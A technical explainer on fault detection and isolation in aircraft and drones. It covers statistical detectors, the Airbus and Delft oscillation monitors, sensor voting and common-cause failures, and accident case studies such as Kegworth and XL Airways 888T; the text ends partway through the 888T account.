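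The designer can make false alarms rare again by having the CUSUM count each second as one sample, but a 2σ fault then takes about 7.5 seconds to detect instead of 0.19. Real turbulence is less regular than this example assumes, and a good model removes part of its effect, so the actual delay lies between these two figures.

Model error can be worse than turbulence because waiting doesn't average it out. If the model of a healthy actuator is wrong by a constant amount larger than μ/2, the CUSUM rises steadily with no fault present. The designer then has to raise μ, and faults about the same size as the model error become undetectable however long they last.

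Tests on recorded data show how far real performance falls short of the ideal. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) compares methods for detecting small chips in a six-rotor drone's propeller blades. With its threshold set to detect 80% of the damage, CUSUM had a false-alarm rate of 55%, compared with 20% for the paper's own likelihood-ratio method. The paper describes 20% as acceptable where a missed fault is worse than a false alarm. That rate may be acceptable for a warning to inspect the drone after landing, but not for a system that changes how the drone flies. All the methods did much better on a second drone with chipped, bent and cut propellers, because the vibrations were stronger.

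Lowering the false-alarm rate can also make a detector miss faults. *Fault Detection under Uncertainty* (2026) tests observers on a simulated wind farm, where actuators turn the blades much as they turn an aircraft's control surfaces. The detector caught a stuck blade actuator in 1.6 seconds and had a false-alarm rate of about 0.08%, but it missed three of the nine faults. One of the missed faults changed the residual by less than its normal variation. If the false-alarm rate applied to single samples, it would be far too high for an aircraft, because a detector taking 50 samples a second would raise about 144 false alarms an hour.

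Zolghadri, who worked with Airbus for a decade on such monitors, argues that academic researchers often underestimate this problem. Many of their designs perform well on average but poorly in extreme and unusual flight conditions, and a manufacturer has to judge a monitor by how it performs in those conditions.

### Oscillating control surfaces on Airbus aircraft

Despite these difficulties, airliner manufacturers have to detect the oscillatory failure case, in which a false signal in the servo loop makes a control surface swing back and forth. The swinging can load the structure beyond what its designers allowed for.

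Goupil, Urbano and Tourneret (2016) explain in *A Data-Driven Approach to Detect Faults in the Airbus Flight Control System* that detecting smaller oscillations allows a lighter aircraft. If the monitor cannot detect an oscillation of a given size, engineers have to assume it could continue, and may have to strengthen the structure to carry the load. According to CORDIS, existing monitors already detect the safety-critical faults, and ADDSAFE studied these cases to save weight.

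Oscillatory faults can be liquid or solid. A liquid fault adds an oscillation to the normal signal, so the surface still follows its commands while shaking. A solid fault replaces the normal signal with an oscillation, so the surface shakes without following commands. The frequency isn't known in advance. Studies typically cover a range such as 1 to 10 Hz, because the actuator is too slow to follow much faster signals.

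The deadline is set in oscillation periods because the effect on the structure depends on the number of swings. A limit of three periods gives the monitor 3 seconds at 1 Hz but only 0.3 seconds at 10 Hz. At 50 samples a second, the monitor would have 15 samples in those 0.3 seconds.

Airbus sets strict limits on both missed faults and false alarms. According to Goupil, Dayre and Brot, in *From theory to flight tests*, the probability that a fault occurs and goes undetected must be below one in a billion per flight hour. If such a fault arose once in ten million flight hours, the monitor would have to miss fewer than one in a hundred. False alarms must be rarer than failures of the flight control computer. An alarm normally makes the aircraft switch to a second actuator on the same control surface, so a false alarm uses up a healthy backup.

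On the A380, the monitor predicts each surface's position from the command alone. To save computing time, the model keeps quantities such as hydraulic pressure fixed at their most likely values. The software splits the residual into frequency bands and counts how often it alternates between crossing a positive threshold and a negative one. A gust or a model error that pushes the residual to one side adds little to the count, so the rule avoids some false alarms that a simple threshold would produce.

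For the A350, engineers kept the counting rule and improved the model. They used a variant of the Kalman filter that estimates the actuator's position together with the parameters that change in flight. This made the residual smaller when the actuator was healthy, so they could lower the threshold. Goupil, Dayre and Brot report that the smallest detectable oscillation is half what it was. Zolghadri writes that the A350 has flown with a certified model-based monitor from this collaboration since January 2015.

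The new filter is harder to tune because, like every observer, it uses a measurement to correct itself. That measurement, the position, contains the oscillation after a fault. The command can also oscillate without a fault, when the control law responds to turbulence. The filter has to remain sensitive to oscillations caused by a fault and ignore those caused by the response to turbulence.

The control law can also mask a fault during detection. In a 2016 paper, Goupil, Urbano and Tourneret tried to do without an actuator model by measuring how closely a control surface's position resembled its command. This worked well when the surface oscillated at high frequencies, because the aircraft does not respond to such fast motion and the command stays steady. At low frequencies, the aircraft starts to pitch and the control law acts against the pitching. The command then oscillates at the same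 frequency as the surface, which makes the two signals look alike, so the method performed worst at the lowest frequencies.

### The Delft detector

The tests so far check whether a residual is improbable for a healthy component, which requires knowing how healthy residuals are distributed. *A sliding mode observer approach to oscillatory fault detection in commercial aircraft* (Keijzer, Engelbrecht and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector that checks whether a healthy actuator could have produced the measurements at all. The detector, from Delft University of Technology, won a competition based on a simulation by Airbus and Stellenbosch University, held at a 2020 control-engineering congress.

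The detector estimates the position p of the rod that moves the control surface. With the signs simplified, its observer is

p̂′ = v + ke + (θ + η) sgn(e)

where v is the rod speed that the model predicts, e is the measured position minus the estimated one, and sgn(e) is +1 or −1 depending on the sign of e. The key quantity is θ, the largest possible difference between the speed of a healthy rod and the model's prediction. The team calculates it from limits on hydraulic pressure, damping, aerodynamic force and sensor noise. The constants k and η are positive.

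Because the last term is always larger than θ, the estimate moves towards the real position faster than the model error of a healthy actuator can push it away. The estimate overshoots, the error changes sign, and the estimate turns back, so the error zigzags around zero. The error's rate of change is more informative than its size, which the observer keeps small even after a fault. Ignoring sensor noise, the error of a healthy actuator shrinks at a rate between k|e| + η and 2θ + k|e| + η.

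From these rates and the limits on sensor noise, the software calculates the minimum and maximum values the error could currently have. A large enough fault changes the rod's speed so much that the calculated minimum exceeds the maximum. No healthy actuator within the assumed limits could cause that, so the detector raises an alarm.

This provably rules out false alarms as long as the assumed limits hold, however the turbulence is correlated. The usual trade-off between false alarms and detection now lies in the choice of θ, although Keijzer and colleagues conclude that it disappears. They guarantee detection only if the fault changes the rod's speed by more than 2θ for long enough. Wider limits cover more kinds of healthy behaviour but also hide larger faults.

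The team tested the detector in 96,000 simulations of cruising flight, with 200 runs for each combination of fault frequency and amplitude. Each run used random values for the actuator's uncertain properties, and the runs covered four levels of turbulence. The detector raised no false alarms. For every type of fault between 1 and 10 Hz, it consistently met detection-time limits of one, three and ten oscillations if the amplitude was large enough. The amplitude it needed rose roughly in proportion to the frequency. Solid faults were easier to detect than liquid ones because solid faults do not average out to zero. In one example, the detector caught a 5 Hz liquid fault in less than a tenth of a second, or half a period.

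In the same simulations, the A380's counting method performed about as well as the Delft detector below 3 Hz. Above 3 Hz, it needed oscillations two to three times as large, and it could not reliably detect a fault within one oscillation at any frequency. The study did not compare the Delft detector with the A350's monitor, which can detect oscillations half as large as the smallest the A380's method can detect. The Delft detector's advantage over current practice may therefore be much smaller.

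Airbus also supplied recordings from three test flights with healthy actuators, lasting 63, 22 and 24 minutes. The detector raised no false alarms, even during hard manoeuvres. It raises an alarm only if the gap between its upper and lower limits falls below zero. The gap was usually about 0.62 mm but shrank to as little as 0.07 mm.

Taken alone, 109 minutes without a false alarm is weak evidence, because it is statistically compatible with a rate of up to about 1.6 an hour. The claim that the method avoids false alarms is supported mainly by the proof, and the recordings help check whether the assumed limits are realistic. The recordings contain no faults, so all the evidence about detection comes from simulation. Keijzer and colleagues call for further tests in extreme conditions, on more detailed simulators and on real equipment.

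The detector needs only 120 simple arithmetic and logical operations per update. Its alarm turns on and off as the oscillation peaks and fades, so the software treats the actuator as faulty from the first alarm until someone inspects it. The alarm does not show whether the false signal came from the current sent to the actuator or from the sensor on its rod, because both have the same effect on the two signals the detector uses.

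## Finding which part failed and how badly

An alarm on an aileron can mean that the aileron has jammed, that part of it has broken off, or that the sensor measuring its position is wrong. The software should ignore the reading and keep using the aileron if the sensor is wrong, but trust the reading and stop relying on the aileron if it has jammed. Confusing these two faults would mean giving up a working aileron or depending on a stuck one.

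### Fault signatures

Software usually isolates a fault by computing several residuals that respond to different components. Suppose it computes three for an aircraft's roll control:

- The position residual is the measured aileron angle minus the angle expected from the command.
- The roll residual is the main gyroscope's roll rate minus the rate expected from the measured aileron angle.
- The gyroscope residual is the main gyroscope's roll rate minus a second gyroscope's.

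In the table, 1 means a fault moves the residual away from zero, and 0 means it doesn't. Each row is one fault's signature.

| Fault | Position residual | Roll residual | Gyroscope residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jammed aileron | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Biased aileron position sensor | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Biased main gyroscope | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Part of the aileron broken off | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fuel trapped in one wing | 0 | 1 | 0 |

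The jam and the two sensor faults each have a unique row, so the software can identify them. But a broken aileron and trapped fuel have the same row, so no algorithm can tell them apart from this table, because it would receive the same data in both cases. By Bayes' rule, if two faults make the data equally probable, the data leave their relative odds unchanged, and the software can only guess the fault that is more common to begin with.

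The rows also depend on how the aircraft uses its sensors. The table assumes that the servo loop uses a different position sensor from the one being checked. If the loop used the biased sensor, it would move the aileron until the reading matched the command. The position residual would then return to zero, and the sensor fault would also have the row 0, 1, 0.

The size of a residual contains more information than a 1 or a 0. In the notation of the fault model, the unexplained rolling moment is

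r = b(λ − 1)u + d

where u is the aileron deflection, b is the aileron's normal strength, λ is the fraction of its effectiveness that remains, and d is the push from the trapped fuel. Suppose the ailerons hold a steady 10% deflection, and the roll residual corresponds to a missing moment of 5% of aileron authority. Ailerons at half effectiveness would explain that, and so would fuel pushing with 5%. The equation has two unknowns, so one deflection cannot settle the matter.

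A second deflection can. If the ailerons move to 20%, the missing moment grows to 10% if they are damaged but stays at 5% if the cause is fuel. Subtracting one measurement from the other removes d:

λ − 1 = (r₂ − r₁) / b(u₂ − u₁)

This gives the size of the fault as well as its location, provided that d stays constant between the two measurements.

An observer can do a similar calculation continuously. *Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation* (2026) adds the size of an actuator fault to the states the observer estimates. In its model, the fault at the next sample equals the present fault plus some change. The derivation first omits disturbances such as gusts, which, according to the paper, generally leave an error in the estimate.

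### Comparing several models

Software can also run a separate Kalman filter for each possible condition of the aircraft and compare their predictions. One filter might assume healthy ailerons and another might assume ailerons at half effectiveness. After each measurement, the software calculates how probable the reading was under each model and updates the models' probabilities with Bayes' rule:

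new probability of model j ∝ old probability of model j × exp(−ν_j² / 2S)

Here ν_j is the innovation of filter j, and S is the innovation's variance, assumed in this version to be the same for every filter. The software then scales the probabilities to add up to one.

For example, suppose the healthy model predicts a roll rate of 10 degrees per second, the half-effective model predicts 5, and the difference between measured and predicted roll rates has a standard deviation of 2. A reading of 6 is about 6.5 times as probable under the half-effective model. If the software starts with a 1% probability of the fault, four such readings in a row raise it to 6%, 30%, 74% and then 95%.

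This simple version would be useless on a long flight because it would be too slow to detect a new fault. Each healthy reading lowers the odds of a fault, and a faulty reading raises them, on average, only by as much as a healthy one lowered them. After an hour of healthy aileron readings, it would take about another hour of faulty ones to reverse the conclusion.

The interacting multiple-model filter, which *MAPS* (2025) uses for adaptive control, avoids this by assuming that the aircraft can switch between models at any time. Before each measurement, it moves a little probability between the models and mixes their state estimates accordingly. If the assumed chance of a fault is one in a million per sample, the fault's probability never falls much below one in a million. In the example, about five faulty readings would then make the fault the more probable explanation.

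A bank of models can still assign a high probability to the wrong fault when the real one isn't in the bank. If the ailerons have lost 30% of their effectiveness, the roll rate averages 7 degrees per second, which is closer to the 5 expected for a 50% loss than to the 10 expected for healthy ailerons. Within a few seconds, the software would give the 50% loss a probability close to one. The probabilities have to add up to one, so the best model in the bank gets a high probability even when it fits badly. The innovations would reveal the mismatch, but only if the software also tests whether the most probable model fits.

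Adding more models reduces this error but can take a lot of computation. *Fault Detection and Identification* (2016) uses four models for a ground robot: both wheels healthy, the left one half deflated, the right one half deflated, and both half deflated. An aircraft with ten control surfaces and three possible levels of damage to each would need 31 models to cover single faults and about a million to cover every combination.

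### Moving the controls to find the fault

If two faults look alike in steady flight, the aircraft can move its controls to tell them apart, which engineers call active fault diagnosis. *Robust Fault Diagnosis by Optimal Input Design for Self-sensing Systems* (2017) defines an input as discriminatory if only the correct model has a residual of zero after the input is applied. In the trapped-fuel example, moving the ailerons from 10% to 20% is such an input.

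The choice of input can greatly affect how quickly a fault is revealed. *Joint Observer Gain and Input Design for Asymptotic Active Fault Diagnosis* (2024) tried 196 constant inputs on the same simulated fault. Some revealed it in one step, while others took at least 42.

On an aircraft, a good test also disturbs the flight. Suppose full aileron produces a roll acceleration of 12 degrees per second squared, as in the earlier example of masking. The software applies 10% aileron for half a second, then the opposite for half a second. A healthy aircraft reaches a roll rate of 0.6 degrees per second and ends up banked by 0.3°. If the ailerons have lost half their effectiveness, the peak roll rate is lower by 0.3 degrees per second, which even light turbulence could hide.

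A pulse five times as strong gives a difference of 1.5 degrees per second. The evidence per sample grows with the square of the difference, so it is 25 times as large, but the aircraft now banks by 1.5°. That may be acceptable at high altitude, but not just before landing. An aircraft that already needs 90% of its aileron authority to stay level doesn't have enough left to run the test in one direction.

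A test therefore only needs to be large enough to give the required certainty. *Input design for maximizing statistical detection of parametric faults* (Münster, 2026) treats this as an optimisation problem of finding the input that makes a fault easiest to detect within set limits. The method did better than passive diagnosis in a simulation of a simple mechanical system, which is a much easier setting than an aircraft in turbulence.

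### Telling a motor failure from a lost propeller

A quadrotor can lose a rotor's thrust because the motor stops or the propeller comes off. In *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues use a separate test for each, and a third for take-off. The software runs 200 times a second on a 1.15 kg drone.

The motor test compares the measured speed of each motor with the commanded speed:

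M = measured speed / commanded speed

The software declares a motor failure when M is 0.2 or less. This test cannot detect a missing propeller, because the bare motor can still turn at the right speed.

For the propeller test, the software calculates how much thrust the four rotors should be producing at their measured speeds. It compares the resulting force and turning moments with those that the drone's acceleration and rotation imply. The differences in total thrust, roll, pitch and yaw give four equations for the four rotors' thrust losses. The software then calculates

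P = estimated thrust loss / maximum thrust of one rotor

and declares a propeller failure when P exceeds 0.8. A stopped motor therefore gives a low M and a P near zero, while a lost propeller gives a normal M and a high P.

Just after take-off, the drone has almost no height to recover in, so the third test uses less information to save time. A healthy drone taking off vertically should hardly move sideways. If one rotor fails, the drone lurches towards that corner, and the software can identify the corner from the signs of the drone's two horizontal accelerations. It can apply the same kind of test to the drone's angular acceleration.

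The team compared this method with one that uses a single observer for all failures. The code for the single-observer method was not public, so the team built its own version and paired it with the same type of controller. In the in-flight tests, which had 20 simulated flights per group, neither method missed a failure or raised a false alarm.

| Complete failure | Diagnosis time, new method | Diagnosis time, rival | Success, new method | Success, rival |
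|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller, hovering | 0.105 s | 0.216 s | 100% | 100% |
| Motor, hovering | 0.032 s | 0.207 s | 100% | 100% |
| Propeller, following a path | 0.184 s | 0.253 s | 90% | 60% |
| Motor, following a path | 0.028 s | 0.225 s | 100% | 70% |
| Either one, taking off | 0.020 s | 0.190–0.195 s | Stayed in control | Crashed |

When the drone followed a figure-of-eight path at 2 metres per second, the new method had the higher success rate for both kinds of failure. The evidence is stronger for motors, where it succeeded in 20 flights and the rival method in 14. For propellers, the counts were 18 and 12, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Two of the flights with the new method failed even though the software had correctly diagnosed the lost propeller. A third method, which uses no diagnosis, also crashed in the take-off tests.

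In a real flight, an operator hit the propellers of a hovering drone with a wooden stick, stopping a motor. The software diagnosed the failure within 27 milliseconds. The drone dropped from 1 metre to 0.45 metres, then climbed back while spinning nearly twice a second (11 radians per second).

The team also flew the drone with one propeller off through a cluttered room while an operator moved the obstacles, and, in a separate test, in low light. The drone later flew with a failed rotor through a forest plot of about 30 by 20 metres, with gaps less than a metre wide. These flights show that the drone can navigate after a rotor failure, but they are weaker evidence of how reliably it can diagnose one.

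### What an 80% threshold misses

All these tests used complete failures. The paper says the method can also detect partial losses, but with the published thresholds it would miss many of them.

If a damaged propeller produces a fraction λ of its normal thrust, then even at full speed the loss is only 1 − λ of the rotor's maximum thrust, so P cannot exceed 1 − λ. A propeller that has lost half its thrust gives a P of at most 0.5. Unless the estimate is wrong, the test cannot detect a loss of 80% or less, and it detects a 90% loss only if the motor is turning fast enough for a healthy propeller to produce 89% of its maximum thrust.

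This probably also explains why lost propellers take longer to diagnose than stopped motors. The team's planner assumes two rotors can carry the drone's weight, so each of the four uses at most half its maximum thrust in a normal hover. P therefore starts at 0.5 or less when a propeller comes off, and passes 0.8 only after the controller has sped up the bare motor to try to recover the lost thrust.

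Both tests could miss a weak motor. Thrust is proportional to the square of rotor speed, so a motor running at half the commanded speed produces a quarter of the commanded thrust. M is then 0.5, well above the threshold of 0.2. P stays near zero because the propeller produces the right thrust for its actual speed.

Lower thresholds would detect these faults, but the controller's response would also have to change. After a diagnosis, the controller sets the failed rotor's thrust limit to zero and gives up control of yaw. That is right for a missing propeller, but a rotor that still produces half its thrust is worth keeping. M and P already measure roughly how severe a fault is, so the controller could instead reduce the limit in proportion to the severity.

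### Learning to diagnose from flight data

Machine learning can replace hand-written rules with patterns from recorded flights. A classifier trains on short stretches of data labelled as healthy or as a particular fault, adjusting its parameters until its outputs match the labels. An anomaly detector can train on healthy flights alone. The autoencoder in *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection*, for instance, compresses 90 features into 32 numbers and then reconstructs them. Because it trained only on healthy data, it should reconstruct faulty data less accurately, so the reconstruction error serves as a residual.

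A classifier can isolate a fault only if it was trained on examples of that fault, while an anomaly detector can respond to a new fault but doesn't identify the cause.

Identifying the failed part and judging how badly it failed both require data from faulty flights, which is scarce because someone has to damage an aircraft and fly it. According to *UAV-SEAD*, the most widely used public collection is ALFA, which contains 47 flights of real fixed-wing drones lasting 79 minutes in total. Its faults are complete engine failures and stuck ailerons, rudders and elevators, so it is a poor source for learning about a weak engine or a sluggish aileron. Among other collections, UAV-FD has flights with chipped propeller blades, and BASiC has 441 minutes of simulated flight with sensor faults.

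ALFA is even smaller when broken down by fault. *TGTV* (2026), which trains a classifier on 46 of the flights, counts 23 engine faults, eight aileron faults, four rudder faults and only two elevator faults. If a researcher holds back one elevator flight for testing, the classifier has to learn the fault from the other. Even if the classifier diagnosed both correctly when each was held back in turn, the result would be statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 22%.

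Cutting flights into short windows produces more examples but little new information. *TGTV* uses four-second windows that end half a second apart, so each shares seven eighths of its data with the next. If a study randomly splits such windows between training and testing, the classifier may be tested on data almost identical to its training data. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* avoids this on UAV-FD by holding out one whole flight at a time. UAV-FD contains only 18 flights, and the paper warns against relying on exact scores.

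The test conditions can also be too easy. *A Unified Statistical Framework for Multicopter Propeller Damage Diagnosis* (2026) notes that many recent studies use simulations or simple flight such as hovering, so it is unclear how well their methods would work on long flights with complex manoeuvres. *A Machine Learning Framework for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Severity Prediction* (2026) makes a similar criticism of earlier methods for specific components, and tries to predict both the location and severity of a fault.

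The most important test for an autonomous aircraft is a fault that was absent from the training data. Ordinary classifiers share a weakness with a bank of models, because they divide the probability among known faults only. *LiteInception* (2026) covers 19 kinds of fault on one type of light aircraft, the Cessna 172, and diagnoses them after landing. The paper acknowledges that the system cannot recognise unknown faults and could mistake a new fault for a familiar one. It leaves this problem for future work and does not measure how often such mistakes would happen.

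*Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (2025) defines the harder task for industrial processes, in which a system has to identify known faults and reject any that were missing from its training data. If it rejects faults too readily, it will also reject known faults that look slightly unusual.

### The wrong engine at Kegworth

Isolating a fault is hard for trained pilots too. On 8 January 1989, a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737-400 climbing through 28,300 feet. The crew felt severe vibration and smelled burning, but no fire warning sounded. They shut down the right engine, which was working normally. The left engine failed on the approach to East Midlands Airport, and the aircraft crashed near Kegworth, killing 47 of the 126 people on board.

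*Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire* (Trimble, 1990) explains that the instruments showed enough information to isolate the fault. The left engine's vibration reading rose to its maximum within two seconds and stayed there for about three minutes. Its fan speed and fuel flow fluctuated, while the right engine's readings remained steady. But the vibration pointer was small, and neither pilot noticed it. When the captain asked which engine was causing the trouble, the first officer replied, "It's the le... it's the right one."

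The captain also reasoned from the smoke, which he thought was coming from the passenger cabin, and he believed that the right engine supplied most of the cabin's air. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737-400*, this reasoning would have been sound on some earlier aircraft he had flown. But on the 737-400, the left engine also supplies part of the cabin's air, and it feeds the flight deck directly. Trimble doubts that this reasoning had much influence in the few seconds available and thinks the captain probably relied on the first officer's answer.

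Nineteen seconds after the blade broke, the captain ordered the first officer to throttle back. The first officer disconnected the autothrottle and closed the right throttle, and the shuddering stopped almost immediately. Both pilots took this as proof that they had found the faulty engine.

The damaged left engine probably recovered because the crew disconnected the autothrottle. It had been stalling repeatedly because it could not sustain the power the autothrottle was commanding. When the crew disconnected the autothrottle, it happened to have moved the left throttle to a slightly lower setting, which the engine could sustain. The crew had in effect performed an active test, but they had changed two things at once and attributed the recovery to the wrong one.

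Trimble thinks reducing power on each engine in turn would have been a reasonable way to find the fault if the instruments had given no clear answer. The crew tried only one engine and shut it down about two minutes after the blade broke. Five minutes later, the captain began to review what had happened, but radio calls interrupted him.

### TransAsia 235

On TransAsia Airways flight 235, the first mistaken diagnosis was probably automatic. The twin-propeller ATR 72, which took off from Taipei on 4 February 2015, had a system that responds to an engine failure by feathering the propeller, or turning its blades edge-on to reduce drag. *TransAsia Airways Flight GE235* (2016), the official report by Taiwan's Aviation Safety Council, found that an intermittent signal from the right engine's torque sensor may have triggered this system, removing that engine's thrust. Poor solder joints inside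 the control unit probably caused the intermittent signal.

The cockpit display on the TransAsia aircraft showed the correct procedure, for a failure of the right engine, according to Insurance Journal (2015). But five seconds after the main warning sounded, the pilot flying called for less power on the left engine. AIN's *Report Says TransAsia Pilot Shut Down Wrong Engine* (2015) reports that he shut it down 46 seconds after the right propeller had feathered. The aircraft stalled and fell into a river, killing 43 of the 58 people on board.

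The Aviation Safety Council found that the crew acted without first following the procedure for identifying the failed engine. The pilot flying had also disconnected the autopilot soon after the warning, which added to his workload. Better fault-isolation software would not have helped much, because the display already showed which engine had failed. A fully autonomous aircraft would avoid the pilot's error, but it could still act on a false signal, as the autofeather system probably did.

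A 1993 industry report cited by the FAA attributed about three accidents a year worldwide to crews responding wrongly to engine or propeller malfunctions.

### Too many messages on Qantas 32

Signature tables usually assume one fault at a time, but a single failure can damage several systems at once. On 4 November 2010, a turbine disc burst in the inner left engine of a Qantas Airbus A380 four minutes after it left Singapore, and the fragments damaged about 650 wires. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013) describes damage to the hydraulics, electrical power, brakes, flight controls and fuel system.

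The aircraft's monitoring system first displayed an overheat warning for the failed engine, then a stream of messages about the other systems. A fire warning replaced the overheat warning for only a second or two. Such a flight needs two people on the flight deck at any one time. This one had a crew of five, and they took about 50 minutes to complete the initial procedures.

Some messages, and some missing messages, had more than one possible explanation. When the crew tried to discharge the engine's two fire extinguishers, they received no confirmation from either. An extinguisher might have failed to discharge, or the confirmation might have failed to reach the cockpit. The investigators later found that the damage had disabled only one.

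Following every procedure could also have made matters worse. Some of the messages concerned the fuel system, but the crew decided not to transfer any more fuel because they didn't know which parts of the system were intact. A procedure written for one failed component may assume that the pipes, valves and sensors around it still work.

The crew also had evidence that the monitoring system did not provide. The second officer went into the cabin, where a passenger who was also a Qantas pilot pointed out a fuel leak visible on the tail camera. The officer then looked through a window and saw that the wing was damaged and leaking. An autonomous aircraft would need cameras and software to recognise such damage.

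The crew could not trace every fault before landing, so they tested how the aircraft responded to its controls. They repeated the tests each time they changed the aircraft's configuration for the approach. It remained controllable, and they landed safely with about 150 metres of runway left.

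## Redundant hardware, voting and common-cause failures

The Qantas crew could land without tracing every fault because enough of the aircraft still worked. Airliner manufacturers plan for failures by fitting copies of important parts. If a second actuator can move the same aileron, the software only has to detect that the first one is misbehaving and switch over, without working out why or how badly. *The Challenge of Advanced Model-Based FDIR Techniques for Aerospace Systems* (Zolghadri, 2013) describes this hardware redundancy as standard industrial practice. The main weakness of redundancy is the common-cause failure, in which one event or flaw disables several copies together.

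### Voting between sensors

A typical airliner has three inertial reference units, which measure rotation and acceleration, and three sets of air-data sensors, which measure quantities such as airspeed. With only two sensors, a disagreement shows that one is wrong but not which one. A third sensor can identify the faulty one by agreeing with one of the other two.

A common way to combine three readings is mid-value selection, in which the software uses the middle value. Suppose three sensors measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing, as 4.1°, 4.3° and 4.4°. The software uses 4.3°. If the third sensor jumps to 20°, the middle value is still 4.3°, whereas the average would rise to 9.5°. As long as only one sensor is faulty, the output stays between the two healthy readings. The method works for slow drift as well as sudden jumps, and it protects the aircraft before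 any software has detected a fault.

Voting therefore also masks faults. The output stays correct after one sensor fails, so the aircraft could fly for months without protection against a second failure. To prevent this, a monitor compares the sensors and rejects one that stays too far from the others for too long. Comparing the remaining two can reveal another fault, but not which sensor has it.

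### Copies of computers and actuators

Flight computers often contain two channels that check each other. In the Airbus arrangement that Zolghadri describes, a command channel calculates the control law and drives the control surfaces, while a monitoring channel checks the sensors, actuators and other computers. If the two channels disagree, the computer can switch itself off and let another take over, which engineers call fail-passive behaviour.

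Identical channels would repeat the same programming mistake and produce the same wrong answer. Manufacturers therefore use channels with different hardware or separately written software. According to *Evaluation of an Independent Flight Control Law Monitor* (Hübener, Luckner and Weber, 2024), comparing such channels reveals both hardware faults and the effects of coding errors. Each Airbus A320, for example, has two elevator-aileron computers (ELACs), as AirlineGeeks' *A320’s Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025) explains. Three computers of a different design control the spoilers and can also move the elevators.

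Important control surfaces usually have two or more actuators, which draw power from different hydraulic systems and take commands from different computers. Manufacturers also keep the pipes and wires apart. The DC-10 on United 232 had three hydraulic systems, but the pipes of all three ran through the tail, where fragments from the tail engine cut them.

### From a runaway to a shutdown

This arrangement needs little diagnosis to detect a runaway control surface. Suppose an aileron should stay at 0°, but an electronic component fails and opens the servo valve fully, so the surface moves at 20° per second. The monitoring channel calculates where the surface should be and compares that with its actual position. In this example, it confirms a fault when the difference has been at least 2° for a tenth of a second.

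| Time | Aileron position | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0° | The component fails and the surface starts to move |
| 0.10 s | 2° | The difference reaches the threshold |
| 0.20 s | 4° | The monitoring channel confirms the fault and orders a shutdown |
| 0.25 s | 5° | The actuator stops driving the surface, and a second one takes over |

The second actuator, controlled by a different computer, then moves the aileron back to 0°. Zolghadri gives two possible responses to a confirmed runaway: deactivating control of that one surface or shutting down the whole computer.

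The threshold can't be much smaller because even healthy channels disagree slightly. If one channel reads the position 20 milliseconds after the other while the surface is moving at 20 degrees per second, the readings differ by 0.4 degrees. The monitoring channel also needs its own position sensor, because the servo loop would hide a bias in a shared one.

The check doesn't identify the cause of a runaway. Zolghadri lists electronic failures, mechanical breakage and computer malfunctions as the main causes, and the first response to all of them is the same. Even if the monitoring channel is faulty, the aircraft loses only a healthy backup in a shutdown. The method fails when the copies share the faulty part. A second actuator doesn't help if the aileron's hinge has seized, because both actuators push on the same surface.

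### Why shared failures dominate

Suppose each of three channels fails about once in 10,000 hours, all three work at take-off, and the flight lasts one hour. The chance that both channels in a particular pair fail during the flight is one in 10,000 squared, or one in 100 million. There are three possible pairs, so the aircraft loses its majority about three times in 100 million hours.

Now suppose that 1% of a channel's failures come from causes that disable all three channels together. This happens once in a million hours, or about 33 times as often as two independent failures. In general,

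rate of losing the majority ≈ 3λ²T + βλ

where λ is the failure rate of one channel, β is the fraction of its failures that all channels share, and T is the number of hours since all three were known to work. For a one-hour flight, the possible improvements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Independent failures, per hour | Shared failures, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Three channels, 1% shared | 3 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million |
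| Five channels, 1% shared | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 1 million |
| Three channels, each ten times as reliable, 1% shared | 3 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| Three channels, 0.1% shared | 3 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million |

Adding two channels makes independent failures 3,000 times rarer but reduces total failures by only about 3%. Reducing the fraction of failures that have a shared cause to 0.1% makes the system about eight times as reliable without adding any hardware. To reach the FAA's one-in-a-billion threshold with channels like these, shared causes would have to account for fewer than one failure in 100,000.

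The 1% is an assumption, and a manufacturer can't easily measure the true figure because shared failures are so rare. Engineers have to look for possible shared causes instead, such as a common power supply, the same software, or a mechanic who makes the same mistake on every copy.

Reporting the first failure also matters, even though voting hides its effect, because the independent term in the formula grows with the time between checks. If nobody checks the channels for 33 hours, that term becomes as large as the shared one. After 1,000 hours, it is about 30 times as large.

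A redundant system doesn't always need a majority of working channels. If each channel can reliably detect its own faults and switch itself off, one working channel is enough. With three sensors, the middle reading is also still correct if two fail in opposite directions. Voting is dangerous when two sensors are wrong in the same direction, which tends to happen when their faults share a cause.

### Frozen sensors on XL Airways 888T

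On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. The *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation* by the BEA, France's accident investigation agency, describes the flight as a check of the aircraft's systems before its return to its owner, Air New Zealand.

According to the BEA's final report, quoted in Albright (2016), workers rinsed dust off the fuselage three days before the flight without covering the angle-of-attack sensors. Water entered two of the three sensors and froze during cruise. Both sensors stopped moving within about two minutes of each other, one at 4.2° and the other at 3.8°. If each sensor failed independently once in 10,000 hours, the chance of a second one failing within two minutes of the first would be about one in 150,000.

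The third sensor kept working, but the two frozen ones agreed and outvoted it. With mid-value selection, readings of 3.8° and 4.2° keep the output between those two values whatever the third sensor measures. The aircraft's monitoring gave the crew no warning. The BEA found that the nearly identical readings from the blocked sensors had disabled the protections that should have prevented a stall.

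The crew then decided to test those protections at about 3,000 feet, although Airbus's manual for such checks specified 14,000 feet. They slowed the aircraft and waited for the software to intervene. The airspeed display marked the speeds at which the software should intervene, but the aircraft calculated those speeds from the frozen angle, so they fell along with the airspeed.

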